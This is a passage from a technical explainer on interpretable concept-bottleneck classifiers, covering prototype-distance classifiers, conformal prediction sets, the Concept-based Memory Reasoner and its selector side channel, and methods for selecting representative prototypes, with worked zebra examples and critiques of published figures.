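The total is 1.4. Of this, 0.6 comes from expected concepts that were not fully active (c₁, c₂ and c₆) and 0.8 from concepts that were active but not expected (c₃, c₇ and c₈). Zhang and colleagues draw the first kind as yellow gaps at the top of green bars and the second as red bars, so the total yellow and red area equals the distance. They call this distance the *uncertainty* of the prediction.

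The chart shows how the image departs from one prototype, but not why that prototype beat the others. The largest item, and so the biggest source of "uncertainty" in the example, is c₇, with an activation of 0.5. It has no influence on which class wins, because an activation of exactly 0.5 adds 0.5 to the distance of every class, whether the prototype has a 1 or a 0 there.

Suppose a second class had the same prototype except that its value for c₁ was 0. Its distance would be 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.8. The whole difference of 0.4 comes from c₁, so c₁ alone explains why the model ranked the first class above the second.

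A total can also hide whether a mismatch comes from one large contradiction or many small ones. A single contradiction, such as clearly visible paws on a supposed zebra, adds at most 1. On the bird photographs, an activation of 0.05 on each of 312 concepts that should be absent would add 15.6, though each activation would be of little concern on its own.

### The classifier is linear

The rule looks like a comparison of whole patterns, but it is a linear classifier. Each concept adds *c*ₖ or 1 − *c*ₖ to the distance, depending on its entry. One expression covers both cases, *p*ₖ + *c*ₖ(1 − 2*p*ₖ), and summing it gives

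*d*(*c*, *p*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ + Σₖ *c*ₖ(1 − 2*p*ₖ).

In the eight-concept example, the first sum is 4 and the second is −2.6, which gives 1.4 again.

Choosing the class with the smallest distance *d* is the same as choosing the class with the largest score −*d*. This score gives each expected concept a weight of +1 and every other concept a weight of −1, then subtracts the number of expected concepts. For the zebra photograph, the zebra class's score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 3 = −1.2.

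Logistic regression, which Zhang and colleagues want to replace, also scores each class by a weighted sum of the concept activations plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. Its weights can be any numbers, so it could reproduce every decision of any prototype classifier by setting them to +1 and −1, but the reverse isn't possible. Zhang and colleagues criticize logistic regression for limited expressive power and for missing interactions between concepts, but their classifier is strictly less expressive and misses the same interactions. For instance, neither can separate a class whose members have either stripes or spots but not both from a class whose members have both or neither.

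*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) had already shown that classifying by squared Euclidean distance to a prototype is also a linear model. With binary prototypes, squared Euclidean and Manhattan distance pick the same class, because they differ by Σₖ *c*ₖ(1 − *c*ₖ), which doesn't depend on the prototype. Zhang and colleagues chose Manhattan distance because it suits sparse lists and is easy to interpret. It does split more simply by concept, but the choice doesn't affect the predicted class.

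In the linear form, any concept on which two prototypes agree adds the same amount to both distances and cancels when they are compared. The zebra and horse lists differ only in stripes, so only the stripes activation affects the choice between them. That activation is 0.9, which puts the photograph closer to the zebra by 0.8. The zebra and tiger lists differ on the other four concepts, where the photograph's agreement with the zebra list is 0.4 for hooves, 0.8 for mane, 0.9 for no orange fur and 0.8 for no paws. The zebra wins because the total, 2.9 out of a possible 4, is more than half.

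So every differing concept has equal weight in the comparison, and 0.5 is always neutral. Logistic regression can adjust both the weights and the neutral value. If grass often hides the hooves, the concept predictor might output 0.4 for hooves when the animal has them and 0.05 when it doesn't. Logistic regression could learn that 0.4 is strong evidence of hooves. In the prototype classifier, 0.4 is below 0.5, so it counts slightly against every hooved animal.

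Direct attribute prediction also weights the differing concepts equally, apart from its correction for how common they are, but it multiplies probabilities, whereas the newer classifier adds distances. With multiplication, an activation of 0.001 for one expected concept can give a very low score to a class that matches on everything else. With addition, one badly wrong concept increases the total distance by at most 1.

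Restricting the entries to +1 and −1 makes prototypes easier to read. For 200 species and 312 concepts, logistic regression has 62,400 weights of varying size, plus 200 constants. To interpret a weight of 1.7 for "striped" in the zebra class, a reader also needs the other zebra weights and the other classes' weights for "striped". A reader can understand a 1 in a prototype immediately, and can compare two classes by listing the entries where they differ.

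The prototype is closer to a checklist than a rule, because the classifier picks the class with the best overall match. Zhang and colleagues describe the prototype as specifying the "necessary" evidence for a class, but no single concept is necessary. The classifier still calls the zebra photograph a zebra even though the photograph's activation for hooves is only 0.4, too low to satisfy the rule "striped and hooved and maned".

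### What a zero means

A 0 in one of these prototypes always means that the concept should be absent, not that it is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues present a melanoma prototype as a set of six skin features, but these are only the concepts marked 1. The full prototype also specifies that every other concept on the list should be absent.

Suppose a photograph of a chestnut horse has an activation of 0.8 for orange fur. If the horse and zebra prototypes both have an entry of 0 for that concept, the colour counts equally against both classes, adding 0.8 to each distance. A person would count it against a zebra but find it unremarkable in a horse. Some logical rules can express that difference.

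*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also describes each class by a binary list, but the entries are features that the network learns without concept labels. For the bird species, it typically keeps 50 of a network's 2,048 features and gives each species five. The score of a class is the sum of its five features, so a 0 has a different meaning here, namely that the class doesn't use the feature. In one example, the lists for Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in a feature for the head.

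The two kinds of zero have similar effects on which class wins. Adding the sum of all activations to every class's −*d* doesn't change the ranking, because the sum is the same for each class. The score becomes Σ(2*c*ₖ − 1) over the expected concepts alone. If all of Zhang and colleagues' prototypes had the same number of ones, this would rank the classes exactly as the QPM rule does, which is a plain sum over the expected concepts. The distance itself still includes the unwanted activations, which matters when someone uses its size to judge how far to trust a prediction.

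Akata and colleagues noted a related choice in how to code the older attribute lists. With values of 0 and 1, two classes count as alike if they share an attribute but not if they both lack it, whereas with −1 and +1 a shared absence counts equally. The prototype classifier's weights use the second coding. Any one bird species lacks most of the 312 concepts, so much of the agreement between an image and a prototype will come from concepts that both lack.

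Norrenbrock and colleagues also forbid any two classes from having the same list, but Zhang and colleagues' training objective contains no such rule. If two similar species had identical prototypes, every image would be equally far from both, and the classifier could not tell them apart.

### Accuracy against logistic regression

Zhang and colleagues compared the two classifiers on three datasets, giving both the same predicted concepts. Besides the birds, they used Derm7pt, a set of 2,000 images of skin lesions, and RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 images of everyday objects and animals. The accuracies are in per cent:

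| | Concepts | Classes | Concept accuracy | Logistic regression | Prototype classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 312 | 200 | 94.86 | 76.46 | 76.01 |
| Derm7pt | 7 | 5 | 88.38 | 66.33 | 64.81 |
| RIVAL10 | 18 | 10 | 99.71 | 99.17 | 98.96 |

The prototype classifier is slightly behind on all three, by 0.45, 1.52 and 0.21 percentage points. Some loss is expected from a restricted version of the same model, but this loss is surprisingly small given how much freedom the restriction removes. On the birds, a concept accuracy of 94.86 per cent means that about 16 of the 312 concepts are wrong in a typical image. Three-quarters of the species predictions are still right, which suggests that most species differ from similar species in enough concepts to be identified despite the errors.

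The gap is largest on the skin lesions. With only seven concepts, two diagnoses can differ in few ways, and a single unreliable concept has a large influence on the classification. That would explain the gap, but the difference is small enough for a dataset of this size that it may be partly chance.

RIVAL10 provides little evidence either way, because the concept predictor is almost perfect on it, and with nearly perfect concepts almost any sensible second step will do well. The comparison supports the claim that choosing the more readable model sacrifices little accuracy. It doesn't support the hope that this model would be more accurate than logistic regression, which was one of the reasons for building it.

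### Prediction sets

The second reason was uncertainty, since logistic regression always assigns a class, even to an image that resembles nothing in the training data. Zhang and colleagues use the distances to produce a set of plausible classes, by a method called *conformal prediction*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the general procedure, which has four steps for this classifier.

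1. Set aside some images with known classes, the *calibration set*, which the model has never seen in training.
2. Measure the distance from each of them to the prototype of its true class.
3. Find the distance *q* that about 95 per cent of them stay within. For 500 images, a small correction makes this the 476th smallest distance.
4. For a new image, output every class whose prototype is within *q*.

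The zebra photograph would get the set {zebra} with a *q* of 1.5 and {zebra, horse} with a *q* of 2.5. With a *q* of 1.0 the set would be empty, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a refusal to classify.

The method is attractive because it guarantees that the set contains the true class at least 95 per cent of the time, however bad the model is, provided the new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A bad model produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper limit, which, ties aside, is 95 per cent plus 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration images. For 500 images the limit is 95.2 per cent, so a procedure that works as intended misses the true class between 4.8 and 5 per cent of the time.

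An empty set always misses the true class, so no more than about 5 per cent of the sets can be empty. On the birds, 53.3 per cent of the prototype classifier's sets were empty.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a *set accuracy* of 94.97 per cent on the birds, and define this as the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. Both numbers can't describe all the sets, because at most 46.7 per cent of them contain anything. The set accuracy must refer to the non-empty sets only. Multiplying it by the share of non-empty sets gives the figure that the guarantee is about, in the fourth column here (all but the set sizes are in per cent):

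| | Empty sets | True class in set, non-empty sets | True class in set, all sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, logistic regression | 29.5 | 92.12 | 64.9 | 1 |
| Birds, prototypes | 53.3 | 94.97 | 44.4 | 1 |
| Derm7pt, logistic regression | 0 | 87.34 | 87.3 | 2.15 |
| Derm7pt, prototypes | 0 | 94.43 | 94.4 | 3.38 |
| RIVAL10, logistic regression | 5.07 | 99.96 | 94.9 | 1 |
| RIVAL10, prototypes | 5.37 | 99.92 | 94.6 | 1 |

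The guarantee fails badly for both classifiers on the bird images, and worse for the prototypes. Zhang and colleagues interpret the higher set accuracy as a sign of valid predictions under uncertainty, but the order of the two classifiers reverses when all images are counted.

The classifier probably refuses so many images because the test images are further from their prototypes than the calibration images were. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals to accuracy on the birds being much lower in testing than in training. They describe the calibration set as held out. But if the concept predictor had trained on those images, its activations for them would be unusually clean, *q* would be too small, and ordinary test images would fall outside it and be refused.

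The distances are of some use as a warning. When the set was not empty, it held one species on average, and that species was wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. But the classifier also refuses many birds it would have identified correctly. The nearest prototype is right for 76.0 per cent of the birds, but only 44.4 per cent are both right and accepted. The other 31.6 per cent are correct answers that the classifier refused, and they make up about 59 per cent of its refusals. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives about 39 per cent.

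Part of the reason may be that the score is the distance to a single prototype. An image with many undecided concepts is far from every prototype, even if one species is clearly the best match. Logistic regression compares each class with the others, so anything that affects all classes equally cancels out. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any score, but that the usefulness of the sets depends mostly on the score chosen.

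On RIVAL10 the method works as promised, and an empty set is not evidence that an image is strange. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, show that empty sets can arise because the classes are easy to separate. The nearest prototype is right for 98.96 per cent of the RIVAL10 images. A procedure set to miss the correct class for 5 per cent of images therefore has to return an empty set for some images that it would have classified correctly, and about 5 per cent of the sets are empty.

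Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies for empty sets. One fills each empty set with an ordinary classifier's prediction, and the other gradually relaxes the thresholds until no set is empty. On the birds, filling each empty set with the nearest species would put the true species in the set about 76 per cent of the time, which is still far below 95 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require sets with several species.

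On Derm7pt, the prototype classifier's sets contain the correct diagnosis close to the promised 95 per cent of the time, but the average set holds 3.38 of the five diagnoses. Random sets would need to hold 4.75 on average to do as well, so the distances carry information, but narrowing a lesion to three or four of five diagnoses doesn't tell a doctor much. Logistic regression gives smaller sets, averaging 2.15 diagnoses, but falls well short of the 95 per cent guarantee.

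Zhang and colleagues also hope that large distances will expose outliers, such as images in which hardly any concept is active, but this can fail when prototypes list few concepts. If every activation is 0, the distance to a prototype is the number of ones in it. A photograph of a blank wall would be at distance 3 from the zebra and tiger prototypes but only 2 from the horse prototype, the same as for the zebra photograph. With a *q* of 2.5, the classifier would therefore label the wall a horse.

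## A prototype as a logical rule

Zhang and colleagues' classifier has one list of concepts per class and treats each concept on it as either expected or unwanted. The *Concept-based Memory Reasoner*, which Debot and colleagues presented in 2024, stores several lists for each class, and a list can also mark a concept as irrelevant. But an image has to match every relevant entry on a list, so the list works as a logical rule.

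### From an image to an answer

The Memory Reasoner treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own set of rules. For the question "is this a zebra?", it works in four steps.

1. The concept predictor turns the photograph into concept activations, as in any bottleneck model.
2. The memory supplies the rules for "zebra". Each rule gives every concept one of three *roles*. A positive concept must be present, a negative concept must be absent, and an irrelevant concept can be either.
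3. The *selector*, a neural network that takes the photograph as its input, gives each rule a probability.
4. The model checks the selected rule against the concept activations. If the rule holds, the answer is yes, and the rule serves as the explanation.

The rules are the same for every photograph, so a person can read all of them before the model classifies anything. Step 4 is plain logic, while steps 1 and 3 depend on neural networks.

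Suppose the memory holds two zebra rules, one for animals in full view and one for animals with hidden feet:

| | striped | has hooves | has a mane | orange fur | has paws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (full view) | positive | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| Rule B (hidden feet) | positive | irrelevant | positive | negative | irrelevant |
| The photograph | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
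| Rounded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A fails because the rounded activation for hooves is 0. Rule B holds. If the selector gives rule A a probability of 0.2 and rule B a probability of 0.8, the model's probability for "zebra" is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

The model can also work with the unrounded activations. Each rule then gets a score between 0 and 1, and the full formula is

*p*(yes | *x*) = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(*x*) · Πₖ *m*ⱼₖ,

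where *s*ⱼ(*x*) is the selector's probability for rule *j*. The factor *m*ⱼₖ is *c*ₖ if concept *k* is positive in the rule, 1 − *c*ₖ if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant. Rule A scores about 0.21, the same as the zebra did under direct attribute prediction, because a rule without irrelevant concepts is simply a full attribute list. Rule B scores 0.65, and the weighted total is 0.56. Debot and colleagues rounded the activations in their experiments to prevent leakage.

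### Rules compared with distances

The photograph was closest to the zebra prototype despite the hidden hooves, because four good matches outweighed one poor one. Under Rule A, good matches can't make up for a poor one, so a photograph that misses one required concept fails as completely as one that misses all of them.

Strictness becomes a problem when rules are long. If each concept prediction were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a rule with 20 relevant concepts would accept only about 36 per cent of the images it should. The learned rule for the Laysan albatross is much longer. It requires nine concepts to be present, such as white underparts and a black eye, and more than 70 to be absent. About two dozen others are irrelevant. The model got 85.95 per cent of the bird concepts right, so it gets about 16 of the 112 wrong in a typical photograph. Unless most of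 these errors fall on irrelevant concepts, the rule will often reject a real Laysan albatross.

The irrelevant role solves the problem of the chestnut horse, whose orange fur counted against it in the distance classifier. A rule can require hooves and a mane, forbid stripes and paws, and treat fur colour as irrelevant.

Several rules also let the model express classes that a single list can't, such as animals with stripes or spots but not both. Two rules are enough for this class, one for "striped and not spotted" and one for "spotted and not striped".

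Rules can also fail to reject strange inputs. A rule that requires hooves would reject the blank wall that the distance classifier labelled a horse, but a rule that only requires features to be absent would accept it. Debot and colleagues trained the model on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with facial attributes. One of the model's rules for "male" was "not bald and not blond", which a blank wall satisfies.

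### How the model learns its rules

With three roles and five concepts, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. With 112 concepts there are about 10⁵³, far too many to try one by one. Debot and colleagues instead have each rule assign every concept a probability for each role during training, for example 70 per cent positive, 10 per cent negative and 20 per cent irrelevant. Training can then improve the model by adjusting these probabilities in small steps, together with the concept predictor and the selector. After training, each concept keeps its most likely role.

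The training objective rewards correct concepts and correct answers, and an extra term favours rules that resemble the inputs the selector picks them for. The user sets the maximum number of rules per class in advance. This maximum was 3 for the birds, 5 for the faces and 20 for adding digits.

### The selector can produce any answer

Debot and colleagues proved that the Memory Reasoner is a *universal binary classifier*. For any yes-or-no classifier *h* that a neural network can compute, some setting of the Memory Reasoner gives the same outputs, whatever the concepts are. The proof uses the three trivial rules mentioned earlier. When *h* outputs yes, the selector picks the rule that always holds, in which every concept is irrelevant. When *h* outputs no, the selector picks the rule that requires every concept if at least one is absent, or the rule that forbids every concept if all are present,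 so the chosen rule fails. The selector can determine whether any concept is absent because it receives the same image as the concept predictor, so the model's output always equals *h*(*x*).

The theorem means that a poor list of concepts need not limit the model's accuracy, an advantage over a bottleneck model. But in the construction that proves it, the selector computes the answer first and then picks a rule that produces it, so the rule explains nothing about the decision.

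Limiting the model to a few rules doesn't prevent this. A choice among five rules can convey up to 2.3 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) gave a proof for a later version of the model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. Their proof uses just two rules, "yes if *c*" and "yes if not *c*", for any single concept *c*. Exactly one of them holds for any input, so the selector can produce either answer.

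Two-rule cases are harder to notice than the three trivial rules. Suppose a model has the rules "zebra if striped" and "zebra if not striped". For every zebra with visible stripes, the explanation would be that the animal is a zebra because it is striped, which looks like a good explanation. For a tiger, the selector would pick the second rule, which fails, so the model would correctly classify the tiger as not a zebra, even though the stripes played no part in telling the two animals apart.

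### Trivial rules in trained models

Models trained on real data also learn rules like these. In one experiment, Debot and colleagues gradually shortened the list of face concepts and had the model predict black hair, wavy hair and whether the person is male. Accuracy stayed high however few concepts were left. With only one concept, "five o'clock shadow", the model learned the same three rules for all three questions: always yes, yes if there is stubble, and yes if there is no stubble. Debot and colleagues accept that these rules aren't meaningful and attribute this to the model having only one concept.

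With twelve concepts, the model still had one of the trivial rules from the proof for each question. This rule required all twelve concepts, including both bald and blond. The other two rules for "male" were "not bald and not blond" and a longer one that also excludes stubble. Most women with brown or black hair satisfy the shorter rule, so it can't separate men from women, and the selector has to do so instead.

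A set of restaurant reviews called CEBaB provides another example. Its twelve concepts record whether a review describes the food, service, ambience and noise as good or bad or leaves them unknown, and the model predicts whether the review as a whole is positive or negative. Both answers had a rule that always holds. Among the others were these two:

- *Negative* if the food is bad, the service isn't good, the ambience isn't bad and the noise level is unknown.
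- *Positive* if the food is bad, the service isn't good and the noise level is unknown.

Every review that satisfies the first rule also satisfies the second. A person shown each rule with its prediction would find the first sensible and the second odd, but the concepts in the rules aren't enough to determine which prediction is right for a review that satisfies both.

### Checking the rules before use

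Because the rules are fixed after training, software can check whether the model will ever break a given requirement. Debot and colleagues write the model for each class as one logical formula. The answer is yes exactly when

(the selector picks rule 1, and rule 1 holds) or (the selector picks rule 2, and rule 2 holds), and so on,

with exactly one rule picked at a time. The check makes no assumption about which rule the selector will pick. It tests the requirement for every combination of concepts and every choice of rule, so a requirement that passes will hold for any image, however badly the selector behaves. For twelve concepts and three rules, that means 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 cases. For longer lists, where trying every case would take too long, standard tools for formal verification can do the same job.

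They used the twelve-concept face model to check that "bald" implies "not wavy hair". The three rules for wavy hair were:

- all twelve concepts are present;
- no stubble, no bags under the eyes, not bald, no big nose, no bushy eyebrows, not chubby;
- no arched eyebrows, not bald, not blond, not blurry, not chubby.

If the concept predictor marks a face as bald, the second and third rules fail, so neither can produce the answer "wavy hair". The first rule is an exception because it requires baldness. Debot and colleagues leave it out on the grounds that nobody is both bald and blond, but nothing in the formula stops a neural network from marking all twelve concepts as present. The guarantee can therefore fail in this one case, though that is very unlikely. Changing the role of "bald" in that rule from positive to negative would remove the exception.

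The check also covers only the predicted concepts. If the concept predictor fails to detect that a man is bald, the model may still label him as having wavy hair. About 13 per cent of concept predictions on the faces were wrong, so such errors could be more common than those caused by the one gap in the logic.

The same rulebook supports two further checks that Debot and colleagues don't report. The first is whether "blond" implies "not black hair". It doesn't, because one of the rules for black hair has no condition on blond hair, so the selector could pick that rule for a blond face. The second is whether "bald" implies "not male". Every rule for "male" forbids baldness except the one that requires all twelve concepts, so by the reasoning used for wavy hair, the model can never classify a face as male once it has marked that face as bald. This is clearly a mistake, and anyone could find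 it by reading three rules, without testing the model on photographs.

If a model has an always-true rule for an answer, nobody can guarantee that it will never give that answer when a certain concept is present, because the selector could pick that rule for any image. The review model has such a rule for "positive", so nobody can verify that it will never call a review positive when the food is bad. The selector's freedom to pick such a rule for any input makes the model a universal classifier, but it also prevents guarantees of this kind.

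### Accuracy

Debot and colleagues compared the Memory Reasoner with bottleneck models that use different second steps, and with an ordinary network without concepts. They also included a *concept embedding model*, which passes on a whole vector of unnamed numbers for each concept. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| | Faces (CelebA) | Reviews (CEBaB) | Adding digits (MNIST+) | Adding digits, 0 and 1 not in the list |
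|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, linear | 49.02 | 45.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bottleneck, neural network (MLP) | 50.29 | 83.70 | 97.41 | 72.51 |
| Bottleneck, decision tree | 49.60 | 83.15 | 96.73 | 77.63 |
| Concept embedding model | 65.44 | 83.30 | 92.44 | 92.94 |
| Memory Reasoner | 63.17 | 85.14 | 97.25 | 94.65 |
| Ordinary network | 65.33 | 88.67 | 83.26 | 83.26 |

A prediction counts as correct only if every answer for that input is right. On the faces, the model must get black hair, wavy hair and "male" all right, which is why all the figures are low. On digit addition, the input is two pictures of handwritten digits, and the model answers a separate question for each possible sum from 0 to 18. The linear model scores zero because no weighted sum of digit concepts can single out, for example, all the pairs that add up to 9. Its result on the reviews varied enormously between runs, so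 it is weak evidence.

The Memory Reasoner came within about two percentage points of the ordinary network on the faces and within four on the reviews. It beat the ordinary network on addition, but that network learned without digit labels and its results varied a lot from run to run. On the birds, the Memory Reasoner scored 60.07 and the ordinary network 64.07, using a different measure on which guessing scores 50.

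For the last column of the table, Debot and colleagues removed the entries for 0 and 1 from the full list of concepts, which has one entry for each digit in each picture. A model that relies only on the remaining concepts can separate 0 and 1 from the other digits but not from each other. If all the digits are equally common, 64 per cent of pairs contain neither 0 nor 1, and the concepts determine the sum. In another 32 per cent, one picture is ambiguous, and a guess is right half the time. In the last 4 per cent, both are ambiguous, and the best guess, a sum of 1, is also right half the time. A model that uses only the named concepts can therefore get at most about 82 per cent right. The Memory Reasoner got 94.65 per cent, so at least 12 points of its accuracy came from information that is not in the concepts, and that information could only have come through the selector.

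For a 3 and a 1, the model can pick the learned rule "the sum is 4 if there is a 3". For a 3 and a 0, it can pick "the sum is 3 if there is a 3". Both rules use the same concept, the presence of a 3. The selector distinguishes the 1 from the 0, but neither digit appears in the explanation.

In another experiment on the reviews, Debot and colleagues gave the Memory Reasoner the rules from a decision tree and prevented it from learning any others. The Memory Reasoner was still more accurate than the tree, and they attribute the difference to the selector.

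### The selector as a side channel

A year later, two of the model's designers, Debot and Marra (2025), made this their main criticism in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They class the selector as a side channel, alongside the unnamed vectors that other models pass to their second step. They also distinguish two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model "interpretable". A model is *functionally* interpretable if a person can follow the step from its inputs to the answer, as with a logical rule. It is *representation* interpretable if a person can understand all of those inputs. The Memory Reasoner has the first property but not the second, because its answer also depends on the index of the selected rule, which a neural network produces by a computation that nobody can interpret.

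Debot and Marra give an example with a related model that writes a new rule for every input. Five concepts are present, and the model answers yes using a rule that requires all five. A rule requiring only two of them, or one that always holds, would have given the same answer. The person sees a valid rule but not why the model used it instead of the others. Debot and Marra argue that this remains a problem even if the concepts contain all the information the network used to pick the rule.

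Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* measures how much a model depends on this extra route. It compares two ways of running the same trained model. In *default mode*, the model works as usual. In *bottleneck mode*, the side channel no longer depends on the input. The score is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same prediction:

SIS = (number of inputs with the same prediction in both modes) / (number of inputs).

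A score of 100 per cent means that the side channel never changed the outcome. For digit addition, the two modes count as agreeing only if they match on all 19 answers. If each answer were scored separately, the modes would agree most of the time by default, because the correct answer to most of the questions is no for any pair of digits.

For the Memory Reasoner, Debot and Marra describe two versions of bottleneck mode. The first replaces the selector's output with its average over the training data. The second applies all the rules and outputs yes if any of them holds. In the zebra example, suppose the average is 0.7 for rule A and 0.3 for rule B. The photograph satisfies only rule B, so the first version gives "zebra" a probability of 0.3 and outputs no. The second version outputs yes, which matches default mode.

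This choice can affect the score more than the model does. Imagine a Memory Reasoner that has learned addition perfectly, with one rule for each pair of digits. With all the rules applied at once, bottleneck mode gives the correct sum every time and scores 100 per cent. With averages, at most one rule per sum can have a weight above one half, so at most 19 of the 100 possible pairs get a yes for the correct sum, and the same rules score about 19 per cent or less. Applying all the rules is the fairer test, and it also exposes trivial rules. If a memory contains a rule that always holds, bottleneck mode outputs yes for everything, and the score falls to the share of inputs for which the model normally outputs yes.

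Because the score comes from a sample of inputs, Debot and Marra attach a margin of error, using Hoeffding's inequality:

probability that the measured score is off by at least ε ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²),

where *n* is the number of inputs. For a measured score of 60 per cent on 1,000 inputs, they give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent. That is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the interval should run from 55.7 to 64.3 per cent. A margin of two points would take about 4,600 inputs. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, but someone who used the example to plan a test would collect too little data.

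### What they found, and a repair

Debot and Marra tested the Memory Reasoner and four other models with side channels on the faces and on digit addition. When they trained the models for accuracy alone, the scores were low, even on addition, where the digit concepts are enough to work out the sum.

They then added a penalty to the training objective for differences between the two modes. For some models this reduced accuracy very little. A simple linear model with a side channel predicted facial attributes with 84.75 per cent accuracy with the penalty and 84.94 per cent without it. The model's largest weights for "young" belonged to named concepts such as grey hair when it was trained with the penalty, whereas many belonged to unnamed numbers when it was trained without it.

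The Memory Reasoner did badly on addition. It was accurate only when it depended on its selector, and was otherwise very inaccurate. Debot and Marra found this surprising, because the model could represent a set of rules that describes addition exactly but wasn't learning the right rules.

To fix this, they took rules from a decision tree trained on the true concept and class labels. They trained trees of increasing depth and kept the one that did best on validation data. Each path through a decision tree is a list of concepts that must be present or absent, so a path that ends in "yes" can be added to the memory as a rule. The model could then learn three more rules. This version was almost perfectly accurate on addition and hardly depended on its selector, so the earlier problem was in the learning procedure, not in using rules.

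The result doesn't apply directly to the 2024 model. In that paper's addition experiment, the Memory Reasoner found all the correct rules without a decision tree. Debot and Marra switched off the training term that favours typical rules, and their selector received the images, whereas the earlier one received only the predicted digits. With the correct rules in memory, the 2024 model would probably score well if all its rules applied at once.

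The repair also depends on having enough concepts. On the faces, the concepts don't fully determine the answers, so a model loses some accuracy if it stops using its side channel. The penalty lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) learns logic another way, by putting logic gates between the concepts and the classes and training them together with the rest of the network.

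### Rules for the concepts too

In all of these models, the concept activations still come from a neural network, with no explanation of how it produced them. The hierarchical version of the Memory Reasoner, which Debot and colleagues published in 2025, also uses rules to predict concepts. A neural network still predicts a small number of *source concepts* directly. The model derives each of the others from concepts it has already predicted, using a memory of rules and a selector for each one.

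The rules could become circular, for example if the model derived hooves from the absence of paws and paws from the absence of hooves. To prevent this, the model learns a ranking of the concepts, and the rules for each concept can use only concepts ranked ahead of it.

In the zebra example, the memory might contain the rule "has hooves if it doesn't have paws". The photograph's activation for paws is 0.2, which rounds to absent. If the selector picks this rule, the model therefore sets "has hooves" to true, even though grass hides the hooves. Rule A for zebras would then hold, but "has hooves" would mean that the animal probably has hooves rather than that they are visible in the photograph.

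The main practical benefit is that when a person corrects one concept, the model recalculates every concept that depends on it. In the experiments of Debot and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of the remaining concepts far more than in a model that predicts each concept separately, although the two had similar accuracy before any corrections. The advantage over other models that link their concepts was less consistent, and one of those models did better on the birds when the corrections came in random order. Formal checks can also cover relations between concepts, such as whether the model ever predicts white wings together with black wings.

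Some of the learned rules are easy to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the model derived "hooves" from "long neck", which fits horses. Debot and colleagues stress that the rules are meant to describe the model's reasoning, not causes in the world.

Other rules are false as general statements. One rule for the birds was "black throat if the throat isn't yellow", but a bird with a white throat also meets that condition. The model avoids the error only if the selector picks a different rule for white-throated birds. Debot and colleagues accept such rules because only the selected rule has to give the right answer. Each derived concept therefore has the same weakness that the class had in the original model, because its selector can determine the outcome, in which case the rule explains little.

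## What makes a concept prototype representative

Debot and colleagues train their rules to resemble the images that the selector picks them for. A prototype's *representativeness* is how well it describes those images. Representativeness involves three requirements, and a prototype can meet one but fail another.

A prototype is *typical* if it describes most members of its class, and *discriminating* if it sets the class apart from others. "Four legs and a tail" is typical of zebras but not discriminating, because it also fits horses and tigers. A class's prototypes are collectively *covering* if every member of the class has at least one of them nearby. Prototypes based on zebras in full view can be typical and discriminating but still leave zebras in tall grass without a nearby prototype.

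In the everyday categories that Rosch and Mervis studied, the most typical members of a category were also the ones that best distinguished it from other categories. In machine learning, a prototype can have one of these properties without the other, because training does not enforce a property that its objective leaves out.

### Covering a class with a few examples

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wrote the demands down as an optimisation problem. Their prototypes are real training examples, and each one covers every example within a fixed distance ε. The method looks for the set of prototypes that minimises

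One way to choose representative prototypes is to minimize the sum of the number of examples that no prototype of their own class covers, the number of times a prototype covers an example of another class, and λ times the number of prototypes.

The first term measures coverage and the second measures discrimination. No term directly rewards typical prototypes, but the penalty of λ per prototype favours those that cover many examples each. Finding the best set takes too long on large datasets, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy search. At each step, the search adds the example that covers the most new members of its class, minus the examples it covers wrongly.

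In a test on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US ZIP codes, the method first chose a "1" that covered 986 of the 1,005 images of that digit, along with four images of other digits. At its most accurate setting, it kept 3,372 prototypes and got 2.49 per cent of test digits wrong, compared with 3.09 per cent when every training image served as a prototype. Because people write a 1 in much the same way, it kept only 7 of the "1"s, but it kept 661 of the 731 "2"s.

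After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only itself. These examples improve the covering but aren't typical. The method selected them because λ was only 1/7,291. A λ above 1 would have excluded them, but the test error was higher at larger values of λ.

Two older methods omit some of these requirements. K-medoids picks central examples of each class without looking at other classes, and it did badly in a simulation where classes overlapped. K-means uses averages of examples, which Bien and Tibshirani consider harder to interpret. Their averaged digits were blurry, and an average of hundreds of English words would mean very little.

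That objection is weaker for concept vectors. If the concepts are hard (either 0 or 1), an average of 0.9 for "striped" means that 90 per cent of the zebras have stripes, which is easy to understand. The full list of averages may still not match any actual animal. Bien and Tibshirani's method needs only a distance between examples, so it would also work on concept vectors, and each prototype would be the concept vector of a real photograph.

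### Showing what the prototypes miss

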